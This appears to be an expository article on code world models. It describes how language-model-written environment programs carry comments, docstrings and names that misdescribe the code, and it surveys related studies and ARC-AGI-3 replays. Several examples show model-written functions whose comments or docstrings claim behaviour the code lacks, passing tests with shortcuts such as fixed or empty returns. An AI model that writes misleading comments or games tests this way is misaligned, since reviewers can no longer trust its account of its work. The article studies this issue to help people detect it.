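# Misleading names and comments in environment code written by language models

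## Environment programs and the text inside them

A code world model is a program that predicts how an environment responds to actions. The environment may be a board game, a card game, a simulator or any other task with fixed rules. A large language model, a neural network that produces text and source code, writes the program from a description of the rules, usually with a few recorded games. The program is most often in Python. A search algorithm called a planner then tries out moves inside the program before making one in the real environment.

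Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an early system of this kind for gridworlds and task planning. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the idea to two-player games, some with hidden cards. In nine of ten games, their agent matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly.

Environment programs are attractive partly because people can read them. *Code World Model* (2026) describes rules written as code as inspectable, testable and revisable. But much of the text in a program, such as variable names, descriptions and comments, is there for the human reader, and Python does not check whether it is true. Lehrach and colleagues measured how well their programs predict and play, but did not count false comments.

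The name "code world model" has other uses. *Code World Model* applies it to a coding agent that keeps the state of a visual world in code while a video model draws the pictures. It is also used for a language model trained on records of running Python programs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these systems by what computes the next state. In some systems, the language model does. In a code world model, as the term is used here, the language model only writes the code, and the model of the world is that code together with the machinery that executes it.

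### The interface

A planner can only work with a program that has the function names it calls and returns answers in the format it needs. This fixed set of names and formats is the interface. An invented toy game illustrates this.

A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The player starts in cell 3 with one key. Each end cell contains a coin, and cell 4 contains a locked door. Entering cell 4 uses up a key, and the door locks again behind the player. The player wins by collecting both coins.

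For games without hidden information, Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, asks for five functions:

| Function | What it returns | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| `initial_state()` | the state at the start | cell 3, key in hand, coins in cells 0 and 5 |
| `legal_actions(state)` | a list of the moves the rules allow | "left" and "right", minus any move off the end; an empty list once the game is over |
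| `apply_action(state, action)` | the next state | after "left" from the start: cell 2, everything else unchanged |
| `is_terminal(state)` | true if the game is over | true once no coins remain |
| `returns(state)` | the final score of each player, valid only at the end | 1 for the single player |

Most of the rules end up in `apply_action`. Here is a version for the corridor, with a mistake in it:

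```python
DOOR = 4

def apply_action(state, action):
    """Return the state after one move."""
    cell = state["cell"] + (1 if action == "right" else -1)
    has_key = state["has_key"]
    if cell == DOOR:
        if not has_key:
            return dict(state)   # locked: the player stays put
        # passing the door uses up the key
    coins = [c for c in state["coins"] if c != cell]
    return {"cell": cell, "has_key": has_key, "coins": coins}
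```

The comment inside the door's block gives the rule correctly, but the line that would implement it, `has_key = False`, is missing. The program copies `has_key` from the old state into the new one, so a player who starts with the key never loses it.

Interfaces differ slightly between research groups. Lehrach and colleagues supply the starting state from outside the program and use a function called `get_current_player` to check whether the game has ended. It returns −4 when the game is over and −1 when chance has the move. They treat chance as a player whose moves are the dice rolls and card deals, so every other function can be deterministic.

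*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same list and specifies what a well-formed program must do in any game. An unfinished game must have at least one legal action, and a finished game must have none. The same action in the same state must always lead to the same result. `apply_action` must return a new state without altering the old one, because a planner returns to old states to try other actions. Serapio and colleagues check these properties on 100 random playthroughs. The faulty corridor program satisfies all of them because none depends on the rulebook's rules for keys.

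For games with hidden information, Aguilar Martín adds `observation(state, player)`, which returns what one player can see, and `initial_states` and `infer_states`, which work backwards from what a player has seen to every full state consistent with it. Suppose an onlooker in the corridor game sees the player's cell and the coins but not the key. Then `observation` leaves out `has_key`, and `infer_states`, given a sighting in cell 3 followed by one in cell 4, should return a single state in which the key is gone. If `infer_states` uses the faulty `apply_action`, the key will still be there. Lehrach and colleagues ask for a less demanding function, `resample_history`, which returns one possible sequence of all players' moves instead of a complete list of possible states.

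### How a planner uses the program

The usual planner is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible futures from the current state, one simulated game at a time. At each state already in the tree it calls `legal_actions` and picks the action *a* with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a))

where Q(a) is the average score of earlier simulations that took *a*, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the number of visits to the state, and c is a constant (Aguilar Martín uses 1.41). The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves with few trials so far. The planner calls `apply_action` to step forward. When it reaches a state outside the tree, it typically plays random moves until `is_terminal` returns true, reads the result from `returns`, and updates the averages along the path. After a fixed number of simulations (200 to 600 per move in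 Aguilar Martín's experiments, 1,000 in those of Lehrach and colleagues) it plays the move that came out best. With hidden information, Aguilar Martín's planner first draws several possible full states from `infer_states`, searches from each, and takes a vote.

During the search, the planner uses neither the real game nor the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in WorldCoder, the Python interpreter runs the transition function at this stage, with no calls to the language model. The planner therefore relies on the program's predictions, whether they are right or wrong.

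*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared planners in a small simulated software project lasting twelve steps. A planner that looked three moves ahead in an exact program scored 7.5, the same as one that looked ahead in the true environment. A simple rule without any model scored 5.0, and random moves scored 3.8. A planner that looked ahead using a language model's own guesses about the next state scored 0.0. The comparison is inexact because this planner looked only two moves ahead, since each episode took 86 seconds even at that depth. Still, it did worse than random moves, which suggests that a planner with a bad model can do worse than one with no model.

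The corridor shows the same thing on a small scale. In the faulty program there are two sensible ways to collect both coins. Going left first takes eight moves, three to cell 0 and five to cell 5. Going right first takes seven, two to cell 5 and five back to cell 0. A planner that looks for the shortest win therefore goes right. In the real environment, that first move makes the game unwinnable. Stepping into the door's cell spends the key, and the player can then either go on to cell 5 and never come back, or retreat and never reach cell 5. The comment states this rule correctly, but it has no effect on the planner. Replanning after every move does not help, because no winning sequence exists after the first move.

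### What runs and what does not

Identifiers are the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions and fields. A docstring is a description in ordinary language at the head of a function, and a comment is a note that in Python begins with a hash sign. Together they make up a program's surface text, the part one can change consistently without changing what the program computes. Python discards comments before running the program. It stores docstrings, but a planner doesn't use them. Names matter only in that the same name must refer to the same thing each time, so consistent renaming, which replaces every occurrence of one name with another, doesn't change the program's behaviour.

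Applied to the corridor, with the comments and docstring removed as well, this gives:

```python
D = 4

def apply_action(s, a):
    x = s["cell"] + (1 if a == "right" else -1)
    y = s["has_key"]
    if x == D:
        if not y:
            return dict(s)
    z = [c for c in s["coins"] if c != x]
    return {"cell": x, "has_key": y, "coins": z}
```

This version returns exactly what the first version returns for every state and action, so the same planner will walk right and lose. The mistake is arguably easier to see here, because the code tests `y` once and returns it unchanged, with no comment to suggest that it changes.

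Type annotations also count as surface text for most purposes. A programmer uses an annotation such as `-> list[Action]` to declare what a function returns, but Python does not enforce it. In one of the programs that Lehrach and colleagues print, for a bargaining game, `resample_history` is annotated as returning a list but actually returns a generator, which produces its items one at a time. The tests only loop over the items, so they pass either way.

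Some names in the stripped version had to stay as they were. The planner calls `apply_action` by that name. The strings "cell", "has_key" and "coins" label fields of the state, and the recorded games fix them. In the tests that Lehrach and colleagues generate, the program's next state must equal the recorded next state, labels included, so a program that wrote "key" for "has_key" would fail even if every rule were correct. Aguilar Martín requires every state to have at least the fields `board` and `current_player`. The words for actions are fixed as well. Serapio and colleagues list the permitted action strings in the prompt so that a program does not fail only because its wording differs.

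In the first version of the corridor program, `has_key` appears both without quotation marks, as a local variable that anyone may rename, and inside them, as data that the environment's designer chose. Numbers can also be data. The MiniGrid maps of *COvolve* (2026), which are small grid worlds with keys and doors, use 1 for a closed door and 2 for a locked one. A programmer may give the number 2 any name but may not replace it with 3.

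A name fixed by the environment is no better evidence that the code is correct than a name the model chose. The environment supplies the label "has_key" in the faulty program, yet the value under it is wrong after the first passage through the door. If anything, the correct label makes the wrong value look more credible. Fixed names do help with testing, because the program's output can be compared with recorded values under the same names. After a passage through the door, the record shows "has_key" as false, while the program returns true. This comparison helps only if the records include such a passage, and acceptance tests, the checks a program must pass before use, can miss rules that rarely apply.

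Names and comments do not affect the planner directly, but they can affect the next version of the program. When a test fails, Lehrach and colleagues' tree search sends the current code back to the language model for revision, and no step removes the comments. They also show the finished program to a language model that writes a scoring heuristic for the planner. A language model can therefore read a false comment both when revising the program and when writing the heuristic, which the planner will run.

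### Five patterns of agreement

For any rule, we can compare what the text describes, what the program does, and what the environment does. Two of these agree if they give the same rule. If the text agrees with the program and the program agrees with the environment, then the text also agrees with the environment, so there are exactly five possible patterns of agreement. The rows below show each pattern in the corridor, where the environment's rule is always that one passage uses up the key.

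| Pattern | Comment in the door's block | Code beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | passing the door uses up the key | `has_key = False` |
| Shared error: text and program agree, the environment differs | the player keeps the key | nothing |
| Masked error: text and environment agree, the program differs | passing the door uses up the key | nothing |
| Text error: program and environment agree, the text differs | the player keeps the key | `has_key = False` |
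| Three-way split: all three differ | the key works twice, then breaks | nothing |

When the code, its comments and the rules of the game all agree, no one is harmed. If the code and comments share an error, the planner walks right and loses. A reviewer with the rulebook can spot the mistake more easily, because it is written in the comment in plain English. Without the rulebook, the same reviewer sees a consistent program, and a later maintainer who relies on it learns the wrong game.

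When only the text is wrong, the planner still plays perfectly, but the error can mislead people. A reviewer may reject a correct program. A maintainer may notice that a comment conflicts with the line beneath it, decide that the comment records the intention, and delete the line. The error is then shared by the text and the code, and the planner starts losing.

A three-way split harms everyone, but anybody with the rulebook can easily spot it. The danger is that someone may correct the comment from the rulebook and leave the code alone. This produces a masked error, in which the program is as wrong as before but the one visible sign of the problem is gone. Correcting only the comment in a shared error has the same result.

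The corridor example began with a masked error, in which the comments match the rulebook but the code does not. Of the five patterns, this is the hardest for a reviewer who checks comments against the rulebook. Reviewing this way is natural because both texts are in ordinary language, so comparing them is quick and takes little programming. The check finds a mismatch when there is a shared error, a text error or a three-way split. It finds none when there is full agreement or a masked error, so a reviewer who finds no mismatch can't tell whether the code is right. How reassuring that result should be depends on where the comments come from. If the language model restates the rulebook in its comments whatever the code does, nearly every program will pass, and passing will be almost no evidence that the code is correct.

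The defect is also harder to find because it is a missing line. Every line in the corridor program is correct as far as it goes, and the comment sits where the missing line should be. A careful reader will still notice the omission in twelve lines. In a longer program, though, the key might properly lose its value in a helper function elsewhere, so the reviewer has to check the whole program to establish that no such line exists.

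Comments can still help a reviewer check a few lines of code against a long rulebook. If the reviewer confirms that the comment matches the rulebook, and then separately that the code matches the comment, they have shown that the code matches the rulebook. The second check requires reading or running the code with the suspicion that the comment may be false.

Real programs are less tidy than the table because the text and the code often agree in some states and not in others. In another bargaining program that Lehrach and colleagues print, a player may agree once the opponent has made an offer, according to a comment, but the code checks only whether anyone has made one. Because turns alternate, any offer made before a player's first chance to agree must have come from the opponent, so the two conditions give the same result. They would no longer match if a maintainer adapted the program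 to a game in which a player can make two offers in a row.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) includes MiniGrid code in which a comment doesn't match the test below it. The comment says the player may enter empty cells, the goal, and the player's own cell, but the test allows any cell except walls and lava. The two rules are equivalent on a map with no other objects. On a map like those in *COvolve*, where a locked door blocks the way until the player has the right key, the test would let the player walk through the locked door.

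Two pieces of text in a program can also contradict each other. In the first bargaining program, the one with the false annotation, the docstring of `resample_history` calls for randomly sampling one of many possible histories. The code instead always sets the opponent's private valuations of the three goods to 3, 3 and 4, and a comment on that line gives reproducibility as the reason. The docstring matches the specification and the comment matches the code, so a reader will miss the error unless they read past the docstring. A planner that relies on this function will always prepare for an opponent with the same valuations. The function's test checks only that the imagined history reproduces what the player saw and did, and a constant guess about hidden values can pass it. The companion program for the same game does draw the valuations at random.

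### Linguistic antipatterns

Software engineers were studying such mismatches well before language models wrote much code. In *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2016) use that term for recurring poor practices in naming and documentation that make names and comments inconsistent with the code or with each other. They catalogued 17 types from three open-source Java projects. Some involve code that does more than its name suggests, some involve names or comments that describe more than the code does, and some involve opposite meanings.

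Two of their definitions nearly fit the corridor example. "Not implemented condition" covers a method whose comments describe conditional behaviour that the code lacks. In their example, `getChildren`, the comment describes an object's children and adds that the result is an empty array if there are none, but the body always returns an empty array. "Method signature and comment are opposite" covers a method whose declaration contradicts its documentation, as with `isNavigateForwardEnabled`, whose comment is about navigating back.

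A third type, "'Get' method does not return", is simpler and also occurs outside Java. *Method Names in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports a function called `get_prediction` that has no return statement.

Arnaoudova and colleagues ran a detector on a range of Java and C++ projects. It flagged a missing condition in 340 of the 5,317 methods whose comments described one (about 6 percent), and an opposite comment in 857 of 33,910 documented methods (about 2.5 percent). The detector's precision averages 72 percent, so a fair share of these will be false alarms. All the code predates 2015, so the rates don't show how often language models make these errors. They also asked developers to rate examples. Among 30 developers who did not know the code, 69 percent of judgements were poor or very poor, compared with 51 percent among 14 who worked on the projects. The project developers' most frequent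 explanation for an inconsistency was that the code had once matched its text and had then changed. Text errors usually arise this way, and a maintainer who finds one has to guess whether the code or the text is out of date.

The detection rules of such a tool would miss the error in the corridor program. The rule for a missing condition flags a method whose comments contain a conditional sentence but whose code contains no conditional statement. Rewording the corridor's comment as "if the player passes the door, the key is gone" would not trigger this rule, because the function contains two `if` statements, although neither concerns using up the key. The rule for opposites checks for antonyms between a comment and the method's name or return type. It does not examine the body, where the missing line should be.

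The catalogue also covers only two of the three items in the table of patterns, the words and the code. It compares words with code and words with other words, but does not check either words or code against the environment. A perfect detector of linguistic antipatterns would flag the masked error, the text error and the three-way split without showing which of them makes the planner lose the game. It would miss the shared error, in which the comment and the code agree that the player keeps the key.

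## How names, docstrings and comments get into the program

The developers whom Arnaoudova and colleagues surveyed usually said that mismatches arose because the code had changed but its names and comments had not. A code world model may be only minutes old when a planner first uses it, so many of its mismatches need another explanation. Researchers write some of the names, docstrings and comments in the prompt, and the language model writes the rest, mostly before the code they describe. The model may then revise the program dozens of times.

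### What the prompt supplies

Lehrach and colleagues print their prompts. Each one gives the game's name, its rules in ordinary language, and a list of functions to write. Each function already has a name, arguments and a docstring, but no body. Tests made from recorded games come next, followed by a list of instructions, including "Do write comments explaining what the code does."

The researchers wrote some of the documentation in the prompt, before any code existed. In each of the two bargaining programs they print, four of the seven interface functions have the prompt's docstring word for word. These docstrings describe what the researchers wanted. They are not evidence of what the model's code does, since a broken function would have the same docstring as a correct one. The false docstring on `resample_history` is a shortened copy of the one in the prompt. It calls for random sampling,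 but the code uses fixed valuations.

Serapio and colleagues adapted these prompts and wrote longer docstrings, some of which contain instructions to the programmer. The docstring for `resample_history` has a sentence marked "CRITICAL" that requires the returned list to be replayable from the start of the game. They print a program for Quadranto, a game in which two players chase each other on a four-by-four grid and each sees only which quadrant the other is in. The program keeps the "CRITICAL" sentence, but the function beneath it ignores everything the player has seen and returns one of two fixed lists of moves. A reader of the program could mistake the instruction for a guarantee that the returned list can be replayed.

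The model can also draw comments from the rules in the prompt, but some rules are much more specific than others. The rules for Leduc poker, a small two-player card game, set every raise at two units in the first betting round and four in the second. The rules given for bargaining are mostly general advice, such as staying patient and being ready to walk away. Yet a comment in one bargaining program explains that an offer made at the turn limit becomes a forced agreement worth nothing to either player. The model probably worked this out from the recorded games.

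Another comment in that program describes a long list of possible deals as a fixed set, "likely for deterministic testing or analysis". The model that wrote the program had probably copied the list from the tests, and it was guessing at the list's purpose. The word "likely" shows that this comment is a guess, but a comment can be a guess without including such a word.

### Text written before the code

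A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, describe how each new token depends on the input and on all the tokens the model has already produced. In symbols, the model chooses token number k from the distribution

P(t_k | x, t_1, …, t_(k−1))

where x is the prompt and t_1 to t_(k−1) are the tokens so far.

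A docstring comes before the body of its function, and most comments are above the line they describe. The model writes this text before the code exists, so the text can only state an intention. A comment at the end of a line comes after its code. In the corridor program, the comment "locked: the player stays put" follows the statement it explains, while "passing the door uses up the key" appears where the next statement should have been.

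The order matters less if the model has already worked out the code elsewhere. Lehrach and colleagues tell it to reason about the game and the tests before writing, and that reasoning may contain a draft. But nothing forces the final code to match the draft or the comment.

The Quadranto program contains a real masked error of this kind. The rules place player 0 at random in the top left quadrant and player 1 at random in the bottom right. A comment in the setup function, "Player 0 in Q1, Player 1 in Q4", matches the rules. But the code below it draws each player's cell from all sixteen and requires only that the two cells differ, so both players start in the correct quadrants one time in fifteen (4/16 × 4/15).

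Comments inside a function sometimes reveal shortcuts that its docstring doesn't mention. In a program for the card game Gin Rummy written by the language model GPT-4o, the docstring of `resample_history` specifies a valid sequence of actions. The function actually returns an empty list, and a comment in the body explains that this is for simplicity. Serapio and colleagues found several similar comments in programs by the small model they trained.

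A comment can be wrong even when it is right next to the code it describes. In another Gin Rummy program, a comment describes the returned value as the most recent action, but the next line returns all of the player's actions. In a second Quadranto program, a comment introduces a fixed series of moves "that lead to a win" for whichever player is asking, but the program's scoring function awards every win to player 1. A model with three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, wrote all of these programs except the one by GPT-4o. Its programs failed most tests of the rules, so they are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would make such mistakes.

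### A score that depends only on behaviour

Lehrach and colleagues test and select programs in ways that don't check the comments. The tests they generate compare a program's output with recorded states, observations, rewards and legal moves. Their tree search chooses which program to revise next by its pass rate and how often the search has already revised it. For games with hidden information, they also produce five programs, let agents that use them play one another, and discard any program whose agent does clearly worse than the best.

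This limits what such a score can do. Write B(P) for the behaviour of a program P, meaning what its functions return for every possible sequence of calls. Let R be any consistent renaming, or any change to the comments. Then B(R(P)) = B(P). If a score S depends only on behaviour, so that S(P) = f(B(P)) for some function f, it follows that

S(R(P)) = f(B(R(P))) = f(B(P)) = S(P).

Replacing a true comment with a false one is a change of this kind, so both versions get the same score, and the score alone gives no reason to prefer the true one. This argument does not apply to names fixed by the interface or the environment.

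The argument compares two versions of the same finished program, so it does not show that true and false comments are equally common among programs that pass. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts of the corridor, always copies the key rule correctly into the comment, and implements the rule in only 60. A test that includes going through the door rejects the other 40. This raises the share of drafts with accurate comments from 60% to 100%, even though the test does not check comments.

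Suppose the model writes a false comment in 30 percent of drafts, whatever the code does. The test still removes the bad code, but about 30 percent of the surviving drafts have a false comment. How the test affects the comments depends on how they relate to the code, and the score does not measure this relationship.

Serapio and colleagues use a behavioural score for training as well. Their reward for a program is

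r = 0.15 S₁ + 0.25 S₂ + 0.30 S₃ + 0.30 S₄

where each S is the share of tests passed. S₁ covers whether the program is well formed, S₂ the general properties that any game must have, S₃ a few short scripted games, and S₄ the handling of hidden information. For perfect-information games they drop S₄ and rescale the other weights. The model writes eight programs for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward applies to the program as a whole, so a false comment in a successful program becomes more likely along with the code.

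Wording does affect an earlier stage of their training, in which the small model learns to predict, token by token, programs that the larger model Gemini 3 Pro wrote. Those programs had to pass behavioural tests, but Serapio and colleagues don't describe checking the comments. If any comments are false, the small model learns to imitate them too.

### Whether comments steer the code

One objection to the invariance argument is that the model reads its own comments as it continues writing, so a false comment could lead to worse code and a lower score. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, tested this on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. They took the opening comments from three stronger models' solutions, placed them at the start of four weaker models' answers, and let the weaker models continue.

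Comments from a working solution raised the weaker models' first-attempt success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points. Random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9 points, so the models seem to have followed the misplaced comments rather than ignored them.

Comments with a small error are closer to those in environment programs. Pan and colleagues had a language model falsify one step or the name of the algorithm in each correct set of comments. This changed about two lines in ten and kept the length and tone. The comments then no longer helped any of the four weaker models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, solved 53.6 percent of the problems without the borrowed comments, 70.8 percent with correct ones and 48.2 percent with falsified ones.

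The objection is therefore partly right, since false text can lower a behavioural score by affecting the code that follows it. But the helpful comments in this experiment were correct about the problem, and could not have been correct about the weaker model's code, which did not exist yet. The indirect pressure favours comments that match the rulebook, so it does not remove a masked error, whose comment already matches the rulebook. It also does not affect comments the model writes after the last line of code.

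The effect may be smaller when models write their own comments. Pan and colleagues report that two models solved 81.0 and 81.5 percent of the problems, although comments made up 0.1 percent of one model's output and 71.4 percent of the other's. They also tried ten prompts to get models to write useful comments for themselves, and the best result recovered about 24 percent of the gain from borrowed comments.

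*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared full docstrings with partial or missing ones, using seven models and two datasets. None of its 28 comparisons found a significant change in the types of error the models made. The study removed docstrings but did not falsify them, so it is weak evidence about misleading text. Neither study used environment programs.

### What refinement does to the text

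When a program fails a test, Lehrach and colleagues return it to the language model with the error messages and an example of each type of failed test. In their tree search, each request is a fresh prompt containing only the program to be revised. An alternative method continues a single conversation, so earlier versions and their comments also stay in the model's context. The error messages show how the program's values differ from the expected ones, so in the corridor, a message could show that "has_key" should have been false, but not that a comment was wrong.

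Suppose the first draft of the corridor program had a shared error, with a comment that the player keeps the key and no line to take it away. A test fails, and the model adds the missing line:

```python
    if cell == DOOR:
        if not has_key:
            return dict(state)   # locked: the player stays put
        # the key opens the door and stays in hand
        has_key = False
```

The program now follows the rule, but the comment still describes the earlier version, so the shared error has become a text error. Lehrach and colleagues stop refining once every test passes, so the model may not be given the comment again after the repair that made it false.

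The model may well correct the comment along with the code, because it returns whole functions rather than just the changed lines, and every request repeats the instruction to write comments. Lehrach and colleagues do not report how often comments go stale, but the number of chances for this to happen varies widely between games. With tree search, tic-tac-toe needed two calls to the language model on average, while one version of the bargaining game needed about 33. These calls are spread over the branches of the search, so the finished program may have gone through fewer revisions than the number of calls.

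Human developers leave stale comments too. *LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an Android project. A method that used to return a set of names was changed to return true or false, but its comment still described the return value as a list of names. The developers deleted that part of the comment without describing the new return value. Two older automatic tools for updating comments kept the false statement. GPT-4o, working inside the system that Ge and colleagues built, correctly wrote that the method "returns true if successful". But its only task was to update the comment, whereas a model refining an environment program has to fix a failed test and can do that without changing the comment.

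An old comment can also help or harm the next repair. Vitale and colleagues trained two language models to fix faulty Java methods. The models were up to three times as accurate when the methods had comments both in training and in use. One of their examples has the same form as the corridor program. The comment describes a method that empties a queue and notifies nearby devices, but the code has no line that notifies them. The repair adds that line. In a masked error, the comment can therefore help the model find the missing rule.

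That result depends on the comments being correct. Vitale and colleagues generated theirs from the repaired methods, so the comments described the correct behaviour. In a shared error, the comment describes the wrong behaviour and could lead the model to leave the fault unfixed. The refinement prompt also contains the rulebook, which contradicts such a comment and may reduce this risk.

### Measured rates of mismatch

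No published study appears to have measured how often text and code disagree in environment programs. The closest figures from 2025 and 2026 come from general software and cover descriptions of code changes, not comments inside the code.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests from coding agents, which are language models that edit software with some independence. A pull request is a proposed change with a written description. The description matched the code poorly in 406 of 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7 percent. Two of the agents had higher rates, GitHub Copilot at 8.7 percent and Cursor at 4.5 percent. The rate was 3.5 percent for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and 1.5 percent for new features.

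*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than human developers' did. This counts against the idea that models are unusually careless with such text. But the 1.7 percent figure comes from a similarity score, and a description can be similar to code without being accurate. The faulty corridor function and its comment, for example, are both about a door and a key, so they might well get a high score.

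Coding agents often update documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that 41.5 percent of their pull requests changed documentation, a high rate compared with earlier figures for how often people maintain comments. Where the order of changes was visible, agents changed the documentation after the code. The study found no case of an agent checking documentation against the code.

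Most research on the comments themselves has focused on questions other than how often they are wrong. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, used automatic detectors to find comments that a language model had probably written, and studied their number, purpose and grammar. They also cite earlier work on Codex, an early code-writing model, whose faulty programs sometimes had "names that indicate incorrect algorithms". *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) sorted the errors in generated comments by type. The main problem was errors of meaning, often statements the model had made up. This result does not show what share of all comments were wrong.

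### Wrong names beside correct comments

A language model can also keep a wrong name while describing the code correctly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave misleading names to parts of two JavaScript programs, a physics simulation and a route-finding algorithm. For example, the simulation used the name "attraction" for the strength of a force that pushes objects apart. Guzmán Lorenzo then scrambled the programs and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make them readable again.

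The wrong names reappeared in the restored code in every run with the basic request (eight for the simulation and five for the route-finder). In 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, the same answer also correctly described the operation, so the name "attraction" might appear beside a correct comment about repulsion.

Telling the model to check the names did not help. Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts, three of which asked for some form of checking, and the wrong names stayed in all 12 runs. When asked to verify, the model took about 53 seconds compared with 37, so it did not simply skip the extra work.

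Asking for a fresh implementation worked much better. "Attraction" appeared in one of five new versions of the simulation, and none of five new versions of the route-finder had wrong names. The main formulas and settings were unchanged, so the model could already name these operations correctly.

When Guzmán Lorenzo replaced all the names with unrelated words, such as "combustion" for repulsion, the model kept those too, so plausibility does not explain why the original names survived. When the replacements were all engineering terms, however, the model corrected them in all five runs. This may be because a consistent set of terms from another field is easier to recognise as wrong than a random mixture.

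The prompt from Lehrach and colleagues asks the model to refine the original program, so refinement is more like restoring code than writing it from scratch. A bad name in the first draft could persist through many revisions. But the code in refinement is already readable, and Opus 4.6 corrected misleading names in readable code in every initial test. In a later trial, though, Guzmán Lorenzo gave a fresh copy of the model restored code with wrong names and correct comments, and asked it to verify each name. The model flagged the wrong names in two of three runs but did not fully correct the code in any of them.

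This is weak evidence for any general claim about language models. One author designed, ran and scored the tests, and knew which names were wrong when counting the 15 of 17 answers. Almost all the runs used a single model, the groups were small, and neither program was an environment written for a planner. The results do show that a model can write a correct comment and a wrong name in the same answer, so confirming one piece of text in a program does not establish that the others are right.

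## Labels borrowed from familiar games

In the environments described so far, the language model received at least some names, from a rulebook or from the fields of a recorded state, but some environments supply almost none. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 hand-made puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a group that tests how well AI systems handle new problems. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few numbered actions, including a click on a chosen cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do, what the coloured shapes are and what counts as winning.

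Suppose that in the corridor game, a yellow square in the corner of the screen disappears when the player first enters cell 4. A model might call the square a key and expect something to block cell 4 next time. It might also call the square a life, in which case it would expect cell 4 to be dangerous and the next visit to end the game. Both names fit what has happened so far, but they lead to different predictions about situations the player has not yet reached, so choosing a name means choosing a hypothesis about the rules.

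### What the models took the games to be

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the reasoning with it. They then looked for patterns across games and models, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43 percent on non-public games, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

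Most often, a model noticed what an action did but did not turn this into a rule for the game. In the game cd82, Opus knew by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint. It never concluded that, to copy the target picture, it should rotate the container and then pour.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong, and used moves to test rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks.

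The third type of failure was winning a level without learning how the game works. In ka59, Opus cleared level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The plan worked anyway because the level was forgiving. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus concluded from its mistaken idea that it should click each target to fill it, and the run never recovered. Anyone who checked only the level 1 result would have taken it as support for the teleporting theory.

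Opus scored zero on the game cn04 after abandoning a correct idea. At step 23 it rotated a shape and placed it successfully, but by step 60 it was trying to make whole shapes overlap and was reading changes in the top row of the screen as progress. ARC Prize describes this as a false theory about progress, a timer and conversion.

The replays contain reasoning traces, and neither model was writing environment code, so they show which labels the models used but not how those labels would have affected a program. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate run designed to elicit descriptions of the game. That run may have produced more comparisons with known games than the model would otherwise make.

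The test software also made learning harder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. The model still saw brief notes beside its past moves, so a label could stay in view after the reasoning behind it was gone, although OpenAI did not test whether this happened. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Some of the confusion that ARC Prize saw in the spring may have had the same cause.

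### Hypotheses written as code

An agent can also write its theory of the game as a program and test it. Rodionov (2026) built such a system in May and describes it in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, starts each game with three nearly empty Python files. It writes the rules of the game in one, functions that reconstruct the starting state and draw the screen in another, and a planner in the third. A simple control script starts the game, signals the agent when to continue and repeatedly prompts it to simplify the program.

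When the agent has a plan, a helper program can carry it out one action at a time in the real game. After each action, the helper compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference. The agent can bypass this helper, but the prompt tells it to treat any difference as an error to fix before going on.

The benchmark's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, rewards completing levels in few actions compared with a human baseline. The system averaged 58.12 percent on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and finished 15 of them. With GPT-5.4, it averaged 41.29 percent and finished eight. ARC Prize's figures came from different games, so they are not directly comparable with these.

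With this system, GPT-5.5 finished all four games described above, scoring 57.02 percent on ls20, 96.34 on cn04 and 100 on ka59. The ls20 result deserves less weight because Rodionov did most of the development on that game. Writing code was not always enough for the agent to succeed. With GPT-5.4, the same system solved one of the six levels of cn04, then took 1,514 actions on the next without solving it.

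Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong model and then keeps refining it instead of considering others. This resembles what Opus did in ka59, except that this agent has also built a program around its mistaken idea.

### What exact replay checks

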